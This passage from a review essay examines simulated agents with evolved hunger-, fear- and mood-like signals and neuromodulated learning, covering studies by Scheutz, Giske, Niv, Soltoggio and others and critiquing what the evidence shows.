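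Dubey and colleagues relate their results to human well-being by assuming that an agent's momentary happiness is the reward it receives, a definition they acknowledge is simple. Under this assumption, comparing agents are unhappy early in life and become happier once they have learned where the food is.

Another description fits the same agent equally well. A fixed aspiration level subtracts the same amount from every reward. In a world without a final state, it follows from the Q-learning rule that an agent with this reward makes the same choices as one that receives the ordinary reward but starts life with every value estimate at

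ρ / (1 − γ)

This is an instance of the equivalence Wiewiora proved between shaping and initial values. If ρ and γ are both 0.9, the starting estimate is 9, while staying at the food forever is worth 10. The second agent's initial estimates therefore rate almost every square nearly as highly as staying at the food forever. Given the same chance events, the two agents behave identically, even though one could call the first dissatisfied and the second optimistic.

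The equivalence holds only for simple learners with a fixed aspiration level. People's aspirations change, and dissatisfaction feels different from optimism. But we can't tell which of the two names is right from the agents' behaviour or their success at finding food.

### When does a signal deserve an emotional name?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after mental abilities. A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott advised calling it something like "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. The evolved novelty signal is a number that depends on the agent's past observations and affects what the agent learns. If it were renamed "signal 5" in the same way, any claim that it resembles an appraisal would have to rest on what it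 does.

Researchers use the names of appraisals inconsistently, so a name is an especially poor guide to what a signal measures. Moerland and colleagues found that different programs derive "control" from the number of visits to a state, from planning ahead or from the agent's overall success. One program uses the same visit count for two appraisals, treating a low count as novelty and a high count as control.

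A more recent example is *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which describes agents with six hand-designed appraisals. The paper defines novelty as how far the agent's choice of action is from completely random. An agent that always does the same thing in a familiar place would score high on this measure, but low on one based on how rarely it had visited the place.

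In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens asks why a signal should count as an emotion, and why as fear rather than some other emotion. Joy resembles the *temporal difference error*, the gap between an agent's old estimate and its new one, which drives learning. Both depend on expectations, fade with repetition, as when someone hears the same joke again, and are linked to dopamine. Broekens does not conclude from this that the two are identical. He wants researchers to agree in advance on tests that a signal must pass before they call it an emotion.

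One proposed test is *fear extinction*, in which an agent learning to walk along a slippery slope should show some fear that weakens with each safe passage. Another is whether emotions develop in the same order as in infants, who show distress and pleasure in their first months and usually show fear at seven or eight months. An agent's signal for fear should therefore appear later than its signal for distress.

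Some agents pass tests of this kind without evolution. *Emergent dynamics of joy, distress, hope and fear in reinforcement learning agents* reports that the order in which emotions develop and the extinction of fear appear in an ordinary learner if joy and distress are derived from its learning signal, and hope and fear from the value of its current state.

Passing such tests is better evidence than a shared name, but some are easy to pass. An ordinary learner lowers its estimate of a danger whenever it expects harm and none occurs, so the algorithm produces extinction by itself. In animals, an extinguished fear often returns after a delay or in a different place. A simple value estimate would not reproduce this return, so the return of fear would be a harder test.

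Evidence from people can also help researchers decide what to call a signal. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had participants learn which choices were likely to be rewarded. Participants' happiness from moment to moment depended on errors in their predictions of how likely a reward was. This gives some support to Dubey and colleagues' use of expectations in a model of happiness. It doesn't show that an agent with a similar signal is happy, because the study found this connection in people, who can report how they feel.

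None of these tests depends on where a signal came from, so an agent with a hand-written formula would pass the same tests as an agent with an identical evolved formula. Someone who accepts the history requirement would therefore also need to know how the formulas of Sequeira and colleagues' agents arose. Those formulas varied, descended with changes from earlier formulas, and spread because they helped agents catch prey in worlds that recurred from one generation to the next. The case for such a history is weaker for the rewards in the Pac-Man worlds, because the experimenters extracted the signals from the evolved formulas and found the weights by sampling.

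Even the evolved formulas lack the coordination that Tooby and Cosmides expect of an emotion, because the signals only contribute to a single number that the agent learns from. Similarly, Broekens points out that fear makes an animal flee or freeze immediately, while a signal that works only through the reward doesn't affect behaviour until the agent has learned from it.

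## When hunger-like and fear-like control states pay off

Several groups have tried to evolve signals that change behaviour immediately, as fear does. Their agents have an *affective control state*, an internal state that sets priorities or biases behaviour across the whole agent. Selection acts on the state's triggers and effects. Most of these agents inherit their responses and learn nothing during their lives.

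### Hunger that spreads agents out

Many internal states guide behaviour without being affective. *Affect and Agent Control* (Scheutz and Sloman, 2001) counts only desire-like states as affective. A desire-like state makes the agent change the world to fit the state, whereas a belief-like state changes to fit the world. A reading of the agent's energy level is belief-like, but the gap between that reading and a target level becomes desire-like if it sends the agent toward food.

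Hunger is the simplest case, and Scheutz and Sloman tested it with agents that move around a flat surface where food appears at random places. An agent dies if it runs out of energy or touches another agent or a hazard. Agents above a certain age reproduce, and the energy for each child comes from the parent. At each step, an agent moves in the direction

s × (hazard vector) + f × (food vector)

Each vector sums up where the nearby objects of that type are, and s and f determine how strongly the agent responds to them. In *reactive agents*, f is constant, so food always attracts them equally. In agents with hunger, f depends on energy. They head for food when their energy is low and tend to avoid it otherwise.

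The table gives the number of agents alive after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs. Each run began with five agents of one kind, or five of each kind in the mixed condition.

| Static hazards (and as many moving ones) | Reactive agents alone | Hunger agents alone | Reactive agents, mixed | Hunger agents, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
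| 30 | 7.5 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

Hunger didn't help agents live longer. When Scheutz and Sloman turned off reproduction and measured lifespans or counted survivors, the reactive agents almost always did slightly better than the agents with hunger. Hunger was useful because well-fed agents left the food and spread out, so their young had fewer competitors nearby. An experimenter who had used lifespan as an explicit fitness score would have selected against hunger.

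The result changes when agents need water as well as food. Reactive agents can then hardly survive on their own, because always heading for the nearest resource is a poor strategy. They also lose to agents with hunger and thirst, even without reproduction. But the advantage of hunger shrinks as food becomes rarer, because an agent that waits until it is hungry misses chances to eat.

Scheutz and Sloman also let the link between energy and f evolve from random starting values. A hunger-like link evolved in five of ten runs without hazards, but in only two with 30 static and 30 moving hazards. In another experiment, all the agents began as reactive, and each of their offspring had a 25% chance of receiving a link of random strength. No reactive agent survived to the end of any run.

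The mutation rate could explain much of hunger's apparent success. If descendants never lost the link, only about one lineage in 100,000 would still be reactive after 40 generations, even if the link did nothing. The sign of the surviving links is better evidence that hunger helped. Links could start with either sign, but the surviving ones had the sign that makes a hungry agent seek food.

### Fear or anger, depending on a sign

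In the same year, Scheutz, in *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments*, gave agents hunger and thirst from the start and let two more states evolve. The agents have an alarm that goes off when they are about to hit an obstacle or another agent. It triggers a reflex that moves them away, and it also raises the activity of a unit in a small neural network. One alarm has little effect, but frequent alarms add up, and the activity fades when they stop. There is one such unit for obstacles and one for other agents. In simplified form, each unit affects the agent's movements like this:

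attraction = baseline + weight × activity

An agent with a negative weight keeps further away after several near-collisions, and Scheutz calls this state fear-like. If the weight is positive, the agent becomes more inclined to press on toward whatever is in its way, which Scheutz calls anger-like. The two states differ only in the sign of the weight. In this scheme, hunger and thirst are drives because they follow an internal sensor, while fear and anger are emotions because they build up from events outside the agent.

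Scheutz ran 20 simulations, each with 30 obstacles and lasting 100,000 steps, or 400 to 500 generations. The weights controlling agents' responses to obstacles and to other agents both started at zero and could mutate. Agents survived to the end in eight runs. Of the 16 average weights in these eight groups, two per group, eight were strong enough for Scheutz to name the state. Five were fear-like and three were anger-like. The largest group, with 23 members, had fear-like responses to both obstacles and other agents, but two groups, of 12 and 16 members, had anger-like responses to other agents.

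Scheutz reports that groups with stronger fear-like responses tended to be larger, but these correlations rest on only three or four groups each. In runs without mutation, basic agents survived in one run out of 20. This result doesn't isolate the effect of fear or anger either, because basic agents, as Scheutz defines them, also lack hunger and thirst.

In *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, Scheutz later summarised this experiment as showing that fear-like but not anger-like states are likely to evolve. That is hard to reconcile with the three anger-like weights, although Scheutz adds that larger studies replicated the results.

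The emotion names are also open to question. An "angry" agent in this world merely fails to turn aside, without attacking anyone, so one could equally well call it stubborn. Scheutz acknowledges the problem with saying an agent has an emotion when a number passes a threshold, and suggests speaking of degrees of affective influence. Kanagawa and Doya's prey raise the same problem, since their fear is the negative range of an inherited reward weight.

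Scheutz wants affective states to be properties of the whole agent. These states do influence the agent's direction at all times, but each changes only one attraction, so a frightened agent is as hungry as before. Scheutz proposes adding connections through which strong fear could suppress hunger, which would bring the agents closer to the coordination that Tooby and Cosmides describe.

### Why the rivals must share a world

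If a researcher builds an agent with fear and it survives, this shows that fear can do a certain job in that agent. To show that fear is an advantage, the researcher must also test other ways of doing the job. Scheutz argues that the rival designs must live and reproduce in the same world, because emotions in nature evolved among competing species. An agent that does better than another when each kind lives alone may not do better when they live together.

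In the hunger experiments, a population of reactive agents did nearly as well as one with hunger in a world without hazards, with 14.6 survivors against 19.2. When the two kinds shared that world, the reactive agents died out in every run. If the two kinds had only been tested separately, both designs would have seemed viable, with a modest difference between them.

Affective control had mixed results in later studies. Scheutz reports that it did better than simple planning, in which agents worked out routes to food in advance. Planning did especially poorly when the researchers accounted for the computation it required. Scheutz thinks affect should be judged this way, since any extra circuits in an animal's brain use energy. A chess player that relied on frustration and pleasure would lose to one that searched through possible moves, but it might win more games per unit of computation.

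Affective control did worse than a simple record of past conflicts when agents had to settle disputes over food. Some agents had fixed dispositions, such as avoiding their own kind and confronting others, which Scheutz describes as fearful and aggressive. Others kept a tally of the conflicts they had won and lost and used it to decide who should get the food. More tally-keeping agents survived than agents with fixed dispositions, at every strength of disposition shown in the comparison.

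Agents also did better in conflicts when they displayed their fear truthfully and others took it into account. Once some agents could give false signals, all the honest strategies did worse. Scheutz suggests this may be why animals' emotional displays seem largely hard-wired. Most of these studies measured resource use only roughly, so they don't show how much affective processing itself uses.

### Fish that attend to food or to danger

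Researchers at the University of Bergen built a model in which hunger and fear affect much more of the agent (Giske, Eliassen and colleagues, 2014, *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability*). It simulates a population of small fish in open water, where light fades with depth. Light helps a fish find food but also helps predators find the fish. Being near other fish makes an attack less dangerous for each individual but increases competition for food. At each step, a fish can move up or down one level or stay where it is.

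Each fish responds to what it perceives according to the formula

R = (P/y)ˣ / (1 + (P/y)ˣ)

where P is the strength of a perception, R is the strength of the response, and x and y are inherited numbers. When P equals y, the response is one half. A larger x makes the response more like a switch. A fish with x = 2 and y = 0.5, for instance, responds with 0.8 to a signal of strength 1, but with only 0.2 to a signal of strength 0.25. Every type of perception has its own x and y.

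The fish then goes through the following steps:

1. It combines its responses to food and to the state of its stomach into a value for hunger, and its responses to light, predators and other fish into a value for fear.
2. Four further genes shift the balance between hunger and fear according to its body mass.
3. The stronger of the two becomes the state of the whole animal.
4. The state restricts its attention. A hungry fish considers only food, which attracts it, and competitors, which repel it. A frightened fish considers only light, which repels it, and other fish, which attract it.
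5. It chooses a depth on that basis, and the process starts again.

Fear in this model does not make the fish weigh danger more heavily against food. It removes food from consideration altogether.

In the group's earlier simulations with this model, from 2013, the sexes evolved different reactions to danger. In one population, when a school of predators attacked late in the agents' lives, almost all the females became afraid, and few of them died. The males stayed hungry and kept feeding, and the predators killed many of them. Each surviving female mates with the largest of three males she meets at random, so a male that stops eating may live longer but still leave no offspring. The males' lack of fear was therefore adaptive, even though it often led to their deaths. Later in life, frightened females swam down only slightly faster than usual, so they were safer partly because their attention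 had changed.

The same simulations produced lasting differences between individuals. In one population, some hungry fish strongly avoided competitors and others almost ignored them. Each fish also had one of two inherited responses to food, and each of the four combinations made up 21% to 29% of the hungry fish. Fish that avoided competition did best in generations with little food, while fish that ignored it did best when food was plentiful and the risk was high. Each type also competed mostly with its own kind, so it did worse as it became more common, and neither type took over. But nearly all the fish behaved alike when frightened.

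For the 2014 paper, Giske and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 20,000 generations in each of four environments. In the most realistic one, all the populations ended up with similar body mass, mortality and depth, but their genes and their tendency to be afraid differed. In the most fearful population, fish reacted strongly to light and predators, and the presence of others calmed them. In the least fearful one, these responses were weaker, and the genes for development pushed the fish toward hunger.

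Selection reliably produced fish that lived at suitable depths, but how often they were afraid depended partly on each population's history, so it could not be predicted from the environment alone. This makes it harder to say what an evolved fear is for.

Giske and colleagues also suggest that emotion systems may have spread because they keep populations genetically diverse and therefore adaptable. The simulations show this diversity, but every fish in all four environments had the same basic emotion system, so the simulations can't show that it did better than an alternative.

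The Bergen group has since turned the model into a general framework. In *AHA*, Budaev, Giske and Eliassen (2018) allow any number of states, such as fear, hunger, thirst and a reproductive drive, to compete for control. They also address *dithering*, in which an agent with two needs keeps switching between them and satisfies neither. A new state can take over only if it exceeds the current one by a margin, which is large when the current state is weak and small when it is strong. A mildly hungry animal therefore keeps looking for food, while a ravenous one can still react to a predator. Agents in the framework's example also predict how each action would affect their state and choose the one with the least negative result. Budaev and colleagues call this elementary self-awareness, which overstates what such a prediction involves.

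### A fast route and a slow route

LeDoux, a neuroscientist who studied fear in rats, proposed that the brain processes threats along two pathways. A short, crude pathway can start a fear response almost immediately, while a longer one through the cortex examines the stimulus and then strengthens or cancels the response. LeDoux justified the crude pathway much as Tooby and Cosmides justify false alarms.

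In 2003, den Dulk, Heerebout and Phaf tested whether such an arrangement would evolve in simulated agents that collected plants and avoided predators by smell. Each agent's network could link the smell sensors to the motors directly or through a hidden layer, but all the connections started at zero. The direct route evolved to produce quick avoidance of almost anything. The indirect route distinguished plants from predators, turning avoidance into approach for plants and reinforcing it for predators. When the researchers disabled one route at a time, the results supported this division of labour.

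The two-route system evolved only when plants and predators were hard to tell apart, the indirect route was slower than the direct one, and both plants and predators affected fitness. If their smells were easy to distinguish, the direct route alone could be enough, and if the indirect route were just as fast, agents would not need a crude first reaction.

The group later added a layer that feeds activity back into the network, thinking it might serve as a working memory. Instead, the activity began to oscillate. Agents with the new layer performed more than twice as well as agents without it. The two-route system also evolved in a different form, in which the direct route energised whatever response the rest of the network selected, whether approach or avoidance.

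The oscillations helped because the parts of the network that favour approach and avoidance inhibit each other. Without oscillations, whichever is active first can keep suppressing the other after the situation has changed. Oscillations bring activity close to zero at regular intervals, so the other response can take over. In one test, the researchers replaced a plant with a predator while an agent was approaching it. An oscillating agent increased its speed by 87% in the next ten steps, and a non-oscillating one by 13%.

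Faster oscillations give an agent more frequent chances to switch behavior. The researchers expected them to be faster near food than near a predator, because an agent should be ready to stop feeding and flee but not to stop fleeing and feed. Across 32 runs, the average frequency was 0.22 cycles per step near a plant and 0.18 near a predator. The difference was larger (0.25 against 0.16) in new runs where the plants moved as the predators did, which suggests that it was not caused by the plants standing still in the first runs. The difference is less certain than the statistical tests indicate, because they treated hundreds of agents as independent even though agents from the same run are relatives.

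Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf later rewrote the program and reran the simulation in *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication* (2021), but only partly replicated the result. In the final population of 22 agents, 41% oscillated, but only the fittest agent oscillated at a higher frequency for food than for predators, by a ratio of two to one.

Hesp and colleagues then used this agent as the ancestor of a population that lived in pairs and could signal by scent. The ability to signal raised average fitness to 3,525, from 2,344 in a population without it. A distant partner could apparently learn from the signals that something was nearby, but not whether it was food or a predator. The oscillations no longer helped. Pairs that had them averaged 2,169, compared with 4,740 for pairs that didn't, although four exceptional pairs account for most of that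 gap. Hesp and colleagues point out that food and predators were in separate areas of this world, so the agents probably had little need to switch quickly.

### Robots with a place for fear

In *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model*, Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017) gave simulated robots a component for fear and let evolution determine how to use it. Each robot looks at a board with 16 items and can store or discard each one. It should store them all in a safe trial and discard them all in a dangerous one. The items look the same in both, so the robot has to act to find out which kind of trial it is in. A wrong choice brings an electric shock, which makes it lose time.

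Each robot's network has an input called "safe sensation", which rises with each correct choice, and another called "fear sensation", which rises with each wrong one. A third input measures the time since the trial began. Evolution set all the connection weights over 5,000 generations. The robots typically began by storing items, as if the board were safe, and used the resulting sensations to decide whether to change their behaviour later in the trial.

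The best robots with feedback connections reached a fitness of 7.51 with a clock and 3.39 without one. Robots without feedback connections reached 6.94 with a clock, but without one they failed to learn the task and scored −0.50. Pacella and colleagues conclude that a sense of time is decisive. But they also made correct choices worth more later in the trial, to leave room for early exploration, and a clock would help under that rule whether or not the task involved fear.

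All five versions of the robot had the two sensation inputs, so the experiment can't show whether these were an advantage. The word "fear" is also misleading, because the input is a count of errors and a robot could use it to become bolder. For example, a robot that discards harmless items on a safe board makes mistakes, and its fear sensation rises even though approaching the items would stop the shocks.

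Parisi and Petrosino had made the missing comparison in 2010, with simulated wheeled robots that look for food and sometimes meet a predator. *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011) describes how they evolved one population with an ordinary network and another with an additional "emotional circuit". Units in this circuit receive signals from the predator sensors and influence the robot's movements. They become active only above a threshold and can stay active after the signal has gone. Both the threshold and how long the units stay active evolved.

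Robots with the circuit stopped looking for food as soon as the predator appeared, while the others took longer to stop and died sooner. Similar circuits helped robots that had to weigh food against water, a mate, care of their offspring, or rest after an injury. According to *The other half of the embodied mind*, these robots can be said to have emotions because the circuit has a clear role in their behaviour. The comparison supports the narrower claim that units with a threshold and a memory help a robot change its priorities. It would not satisfy Scheutz, because the two populations lived separately.

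### When such states help

An affective control state seems most useful to an agent with several needs that it can't meet at the same time. Hunger did not help Scheutz and Sloman's agents live longer when they needed only food, but it did once they needed water too. Parisi and Petrosino's robots all had to give up one goal to pursue another.

Speed also matters. The fast route in the Amsterdam simulations evolved only when careful processing took longer, and oscillations stopped being useful in a world where agents seldom had to change course. Information must also be poor, because the fast route evolved only if plants and predators smelled alike. Where agents could easily collect better information, as with the tally of past conflicts, a fixed disposition did worse. Finally, food must be plentiful enough that an agent can safely ignore it.

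The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Scheutz and Sloman varied the food supply, the number of needs and reproduction, and den Dulk and colleagues varied task difficulty. But Hesp and colleagues changed several things at once, so separating food from predators is only the most likely reason oscillations stopped helping.

The studies also differ in how much of each state the researchers supplied.

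| Simulation | Supplied by the researchers | Left to selection | Comparison without the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheutz and Sloman, hunger | A possible link from energy to the attraction of food | Sign and strength of the link | Yes, in the same world |
| Scheutz, fear and anger | Units that add up alarms | Sign and strength of their effect | Only with agents that also lacked hunger and thirst |
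| Giske and colleagues, fish | Competition between hunger and fear, and the attention that goes with each | Sensitivity to each perception, and changes with growth | No |
| Den Dulk and colleagues, two routes | A possible direct and indirect route | All connection weights | Yes, by disabling each route |
| Later Amsterdam simulations, oscillations | A layer that feeds activity back | All connection weights | Yes, in separate runs |
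| Pacella and colleagues, robots | Inputs that count errors and successes, and a clock | All connection weights | No |
| Parisi and Petrosino, robots | Extra units connected to the predator sensors | Weights, threshold and persistence | Yes, in separate runs |

Only the oscillations appeared without anyone planning them. Den Dulk and colleagues looked for two routes and provided space for both, but selection determined what each route did. In the other studies, the researchers chose in advance what the state would respond to or affect, and selection tuned it.

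The states that most resemble fear are also the ones researchers did most to design. The fish come closest to the coordination that Tooby and Cosmides require, because fear changes what they notice, what attracts them and where they go. But every fish in the model could feel fear from the start, so selection explains how easily a fish becomes afraid, not why it has a state that makes it ignore food. The oscillations are more likely to exist because they helped earlier agents, but they are much less like an emotion. They make it easier to switch between responses, and when Hesp and colleagues repeated the experiment, only one agent showed a clear link between the oscillations and good and bad stimuli.

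## Evolved neuromodulation and its likeness to mood and arousal

The simulated hunger and fear described so far mostly change what an agent does next. Mood and arousal (how calm or keyed-up an animal is) also seem to change how the animal learns and how strongly it reacts in general. In animals, these broad changes depend partly on *neuromodulation*, signalling that changes how other neurons respond or learn rather than passing on specific content. The chemicals dopamine and serotonin work this way. Several groups have evolved similar signals in artificial networks, mostly ones that control learning.

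### Learning under the control of a third neuron

A network can learn by changing the strengths, or *weights*, of the connections between its neurons. In *Hebbian plasticity*, the change depends only on the two neurons that a connection joins. The simplest version strengthens the connection when both are active together:

change in weight = η × x × y

Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y that of the receiving neuron, and η the learning rate. The rule strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, whether or not the result is useful. If a rat turns left at a junction and finds nothing, its neurons for "junction" and "left" were still active together, so the rule makes another left turn more likely.

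Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, add a third neuron that controls the change:

change in weight = tanh(m/2) × δ, where δ = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

The agent inherits the numbers A, B, C, D and η, which define its basic learning rule. The signal m is the total that the receiving neuron gets from *modulatory neurons*, and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. Modulatory neurons only affect how the receiving neuron's incoming connections change, and don't excite or inhibit the neuron itself.

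Suppose that A is 1, that B, C and D are 0, and that η is 0.5. If x is 0.8 and y is 0.5, then δ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A connection with a weight of 1 then changes as follows:

| Modulatory signal m | tanh(m/2) | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | +0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −2 | −0.76 | −0.15 | 0.85 |

The same activity in the same two neurons can therefore strengthen a connection, weaken it or leave it unchanged. A rat whose signal was positive after food, negative after an empty arm and zero in the corridors would learn where to turn and remember it on the way home. The rule allows such a signal, but the wiring that produces it has to evolve.

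### Bees that avoid risk

An early study, *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002), used a simpler version in which the third neuron can only switch learning on or off. Its simulated bees each make 100 flights over a field of blue and yellow flowers. A bee's fitness is the average amount of nectar it collects. Flowers of one colour always contain 0.7 microlitres. One in five flowers of the other colour contains 1 microlitre and the rest are empty, for an average of 0.2 microlitres. The better colour varies at random between generations, and the colours swap roles partway through each bee's life, so a bee has to learn which one to visit.

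Each simulated bee has 28 genes, 13 of which determine how it learns. Some of these are switches that make learning in one part of its neural network depend on activity in another. With the right switch, the connections that carry colour information change only when the bee lands on a flower and samples it.

Only five of ten runs produced bees that learned from nectar. Bees in all ten runs evolved to avoid landing on bare ground, but learning required eight genes, including the switch that ties learning to nectar, to reach suitable values almost simultaneously. Bees with unsuitable values for just one or two of these genes failed. When both colours were unreliable, no learning evolved even after thousands of generations. Selection can evidently fail to produce a useful way of learning because the intermediate steps bring no benefit.

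Niv and colleagues then offered the successful bees a choice between a colour that always gave 0.5 microlitres and one that gave 1 microlitre half the time. The averages are equal, but the bees clearly preferred the reliable colour. Real bumblebees do the same. In one experiment they made about 85% of their visits to reliable flowers, although the unreliable ones were just as good on average.

The usual explanation is that an animal values the second microlitre less than the first, so a gamble is worth less to it than a certainty. The simulated bees had no such preference, because their reward was simply the amount of nectar. They avoided risk because they learned fast. Their learning rates were around 0.8, so in simplified form each visit changes a bee's expectation like this:

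new expectation = old expectation + 0.8 × (nectar found − old expectation)

Suppose a bee expects 0.5 from both colours and lands on an empty flower of the unreliable colour. Its expectation for that colour falls to 0.1, so it switches to the reliable colour and learns nothing more about the other while it stays there. If it goes back and finds a full flower, its expectation rises to 0.82, but the next empty flower lowers it to 0.16. Niv and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that any learner of this simple kind visits the unreliable colour less than half the time, and less often the faster it learns.

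The bees' caution was a by-product of selection for fast learning. Niv and colleagues evolved other bees in a world where every flower of one colour gave 0.8 microlitres of nectar and every flower of the other gave 0.3. None of these bees' ancestors had met an unreliable flower, but the bees avoided the unreliable colour too. Selection had favoured fast learning because the colours swapped rewards. An observer might call the bees anxious, but on the selected-effects account their caution, like the thumping of a heart, has no function.

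Another detail of the evolved rule is more like a mood. In three of the five successful runs, a disappointing flower also lowered what a bee expected from flowers of the other colour, and a good surprise raised it. People in a bad mood also expect less from things that had nothing to do with what upset them. However, most or all of the bees in the other two runs had the opposite tendency, so selection did not consistently favour this mood-like effect.

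### Modulatory neurons in mazes

Niv and colleagues fixed the general layout of the network in advance. In *Evolving Neuromodulatory Topologies for Reinforcement Learning-like Problems* (2007), Soltoggio, Dürr and colleagues let the layout evolve too, and their networks did better at the foraging task than those of Niv's simulated bees.

The 2008 study used mazes instead. In a T-maze, an agent goes down a corridor and turns left or right at a junction. One arm has a reward of 1 and the other 0.2. The agent must then return home before the next trip. The large reward changes place after about 50 trips, so the agent has to notice the change, explore and relearn the route. A harder version has two junctions in a row and four possible ends. Agents make 100 trips in the single maze and 200 in the double one, and their fitness is the total reward minus penalties for crashing or failing to return.

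Mutations could add, duplicate or delete neurons, and a newly inserted neuron was equally likely to be standard or modulatory. Soltoggio and colleagues compared three kinds of network, with 50 evolutionary runs for each:

- In *fixed-weight* networks, connections never changed during an agent's life.
- In *plastic* networks, the modulatory signal was always 1, so all connections kept changing.
- In *modulatory* networks, the signal depended on whatever modulatory neurons had evolved.

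Plastic networks did far better than fixed-weight ones. Modulation helped only a little in the single maze but considerably in the double maze, where modulatory networks came close to the maximum possible average of 195.2. The size of the advantage depended on settings such as population size and mutation rate, but modulatory networks still did better in preliminary tests with other settings.

A network can contain modulatory neurons just because mutation keeps inserting them. They were more common than standard neurons even in runs where they had no effect. Soltoggio and colleagues therefore continued evolution for another thousand generations with mutations that could delete neurons but not add them. Modulatory neurons disappeared completely from the runs where they had no effect, but an average of two per network survived where they could affect learning. This is unusually direct evidence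 of selection, because networks that lost these neurons must have died out.

The researchers also switched off modulation in networks that had evolved with it. The agents still followed corridors and did not crash more often, but most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was. These networks generally did worse than networks that had evolved without modulation. The rest of the network had thus evolved to depend on modulation.

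### Signals that change responses

Neuromodulators also change how strongly neurons respond, which is closer to arousal. Husbands, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, took their inspiration from nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through brain tissue and affects neurons that have no connection to its source. Neurons in their *GasNets* have positions on a plane, and some can emit virtual gases that affect all neurons within a certain distance. The output of a neuron is

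tanh(k × input + bias)

where one gas raises k and the other lowers it. With an input of 0.5 and no bias, the output is 0.46 if k is 1 and 0.96 if k is 4. If k is −1, the response reverses to −0.46. The gas builds up while a neuron emits it and fades gradually afterwards. The weights of the connections never change.

Husbands and colleagues evolved these networks to control a robot that had to tell a triangle from a rectangle under very uneven lighting. Successful robots evolved considerably faster with the gases than without them. Husbands's *Evolving Robot Behaviours with Diffusing Gas Networks* reports that GasNets needed roughly a tenth as many evaluations as more conventional networks. *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity* (Smith, Husbands and colleagues, 2002) attributes the advantage to the wide range of speeds at which the gases can act. The gases give evolution a simple way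 to produce effects that last longer than their causes.

All these experiments used an explicit fitness function. *Evaluating Topological Models of Neuromodulation in Polyworld* (Yoder and Yaeger, 2014) tested different arrangements of neuromodulation in a simulated ecology where creatures with neural networks have to find food and mates. Fitness in such a world can be endogenous, arising from survival and reproduction, and a modulatory signal could come to reflect a creature's energy supply.

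More recent work shows that modulation has limits. In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) evolved networks that each had to perform five simple logic tasks, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on, or whether both are. The researchers modulated each network with four numbers, set by hand for each task, and evolution determined how sensitive each neuron was to three of them. With a standard response curve for the neurons, no network mastered all five tasks, even after 1,000 generations. When the researchers also changed the shape of the curve from task to task, all 30 runs succeeded, typically within 14 generations. When they kept the changing curves but used the same modulation for every task, every run failed.

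Claret and colleagues name their four numbers after dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine but state that the labels have no physiological meaning. The "acetylcholine" number, for example, only turns a yes into a no. McDermott's warning about names applies here. The numbers also depend only on the task, so they don't reflect how well the network is doing.

Gradient descent found a solution on every run with the standard response curve and the better of two learning rates. The network was therefore capable of the tasks, and the failure came from the search method. A different evolutionary method succeeded in 76.7% of runs, so the problem was not with evolution in general.

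### Modulation without evolution

Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Backpropamine*, were the first to train modulated plasticity by gradient descent. Each connection in their networks has a fixed part w and a part that changes during life:

total weight = w + αh

h ← h + Mxy

where h starts each life at zero and stays between −1 and 1, and α determines how much it matters. M is a modulatory signal that the network computes for itself from moment to moment. Between lives, gradient descent adjusts w, α and the connections that produce M, so that later lives go better. This is an outer loop, but one without a population or parents.

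Miconi and colleagues also tried a version inspired by dopamine, which can strengthen connections that were active up to about a second before the dopamine arrived. Each connection keeps a fading record of its recent activity, and M determines how much of that record is added to h. A reward can then affect the connections that led to it, even if they are no longer active.

In one task, the network received pairs of cues and had to indicate whether each pair contained a target. It could learn which cue was the target only by trial and error, and the target and cues changed with every life. Networks with modulated plasticity learned the task, while networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity failed. Modulated networks also did better at finding a hidden reward in a maze.

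The third task was predicting the next word in a text. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is lower when the predictions are better. Modulation reduced it from 104.26 to 102.48 in a small network and from 62.48 to 61.44 in a larger one. These gains are small, and Transformers have since largely replaced this type of network in language models. The results still show that a modulatory signal can be useful in a system that receives no rewards and has nothing resembling a body.

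Research since then has continued both with and without evolution. *NeuMoSync* (2026) describes a network with a global modulatory mechanism, trained as a whole to adapt quickly to a sequence of tasks. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) evolves a network's layout but uses the environment's reward directly as the modulatory signal. According to the paper, this is enough for state-of-the-art performance in continuous control tasks, so evolving dedicated modulatory neurons may often be unnecessary. But using the reward as the signal means that a designer has already decided what counts as good.

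### Four chemicals and four settings

Kenji Doya, who later worked on the evolution of fear in prey, proposed a more specific link between neuromodulation and emotion in *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999). Any reinforcement learner has settings that an engineer usually tunes by hand. Doya suggested that animals tune them with chemicals that spread widely through the brain, and he developed the idea in a 2002 paper.

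| Chemical | What it signals or sets | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Makes the action just taken more likely |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Gives later rewards more weight |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Makes choices less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Makes new experience count for more |

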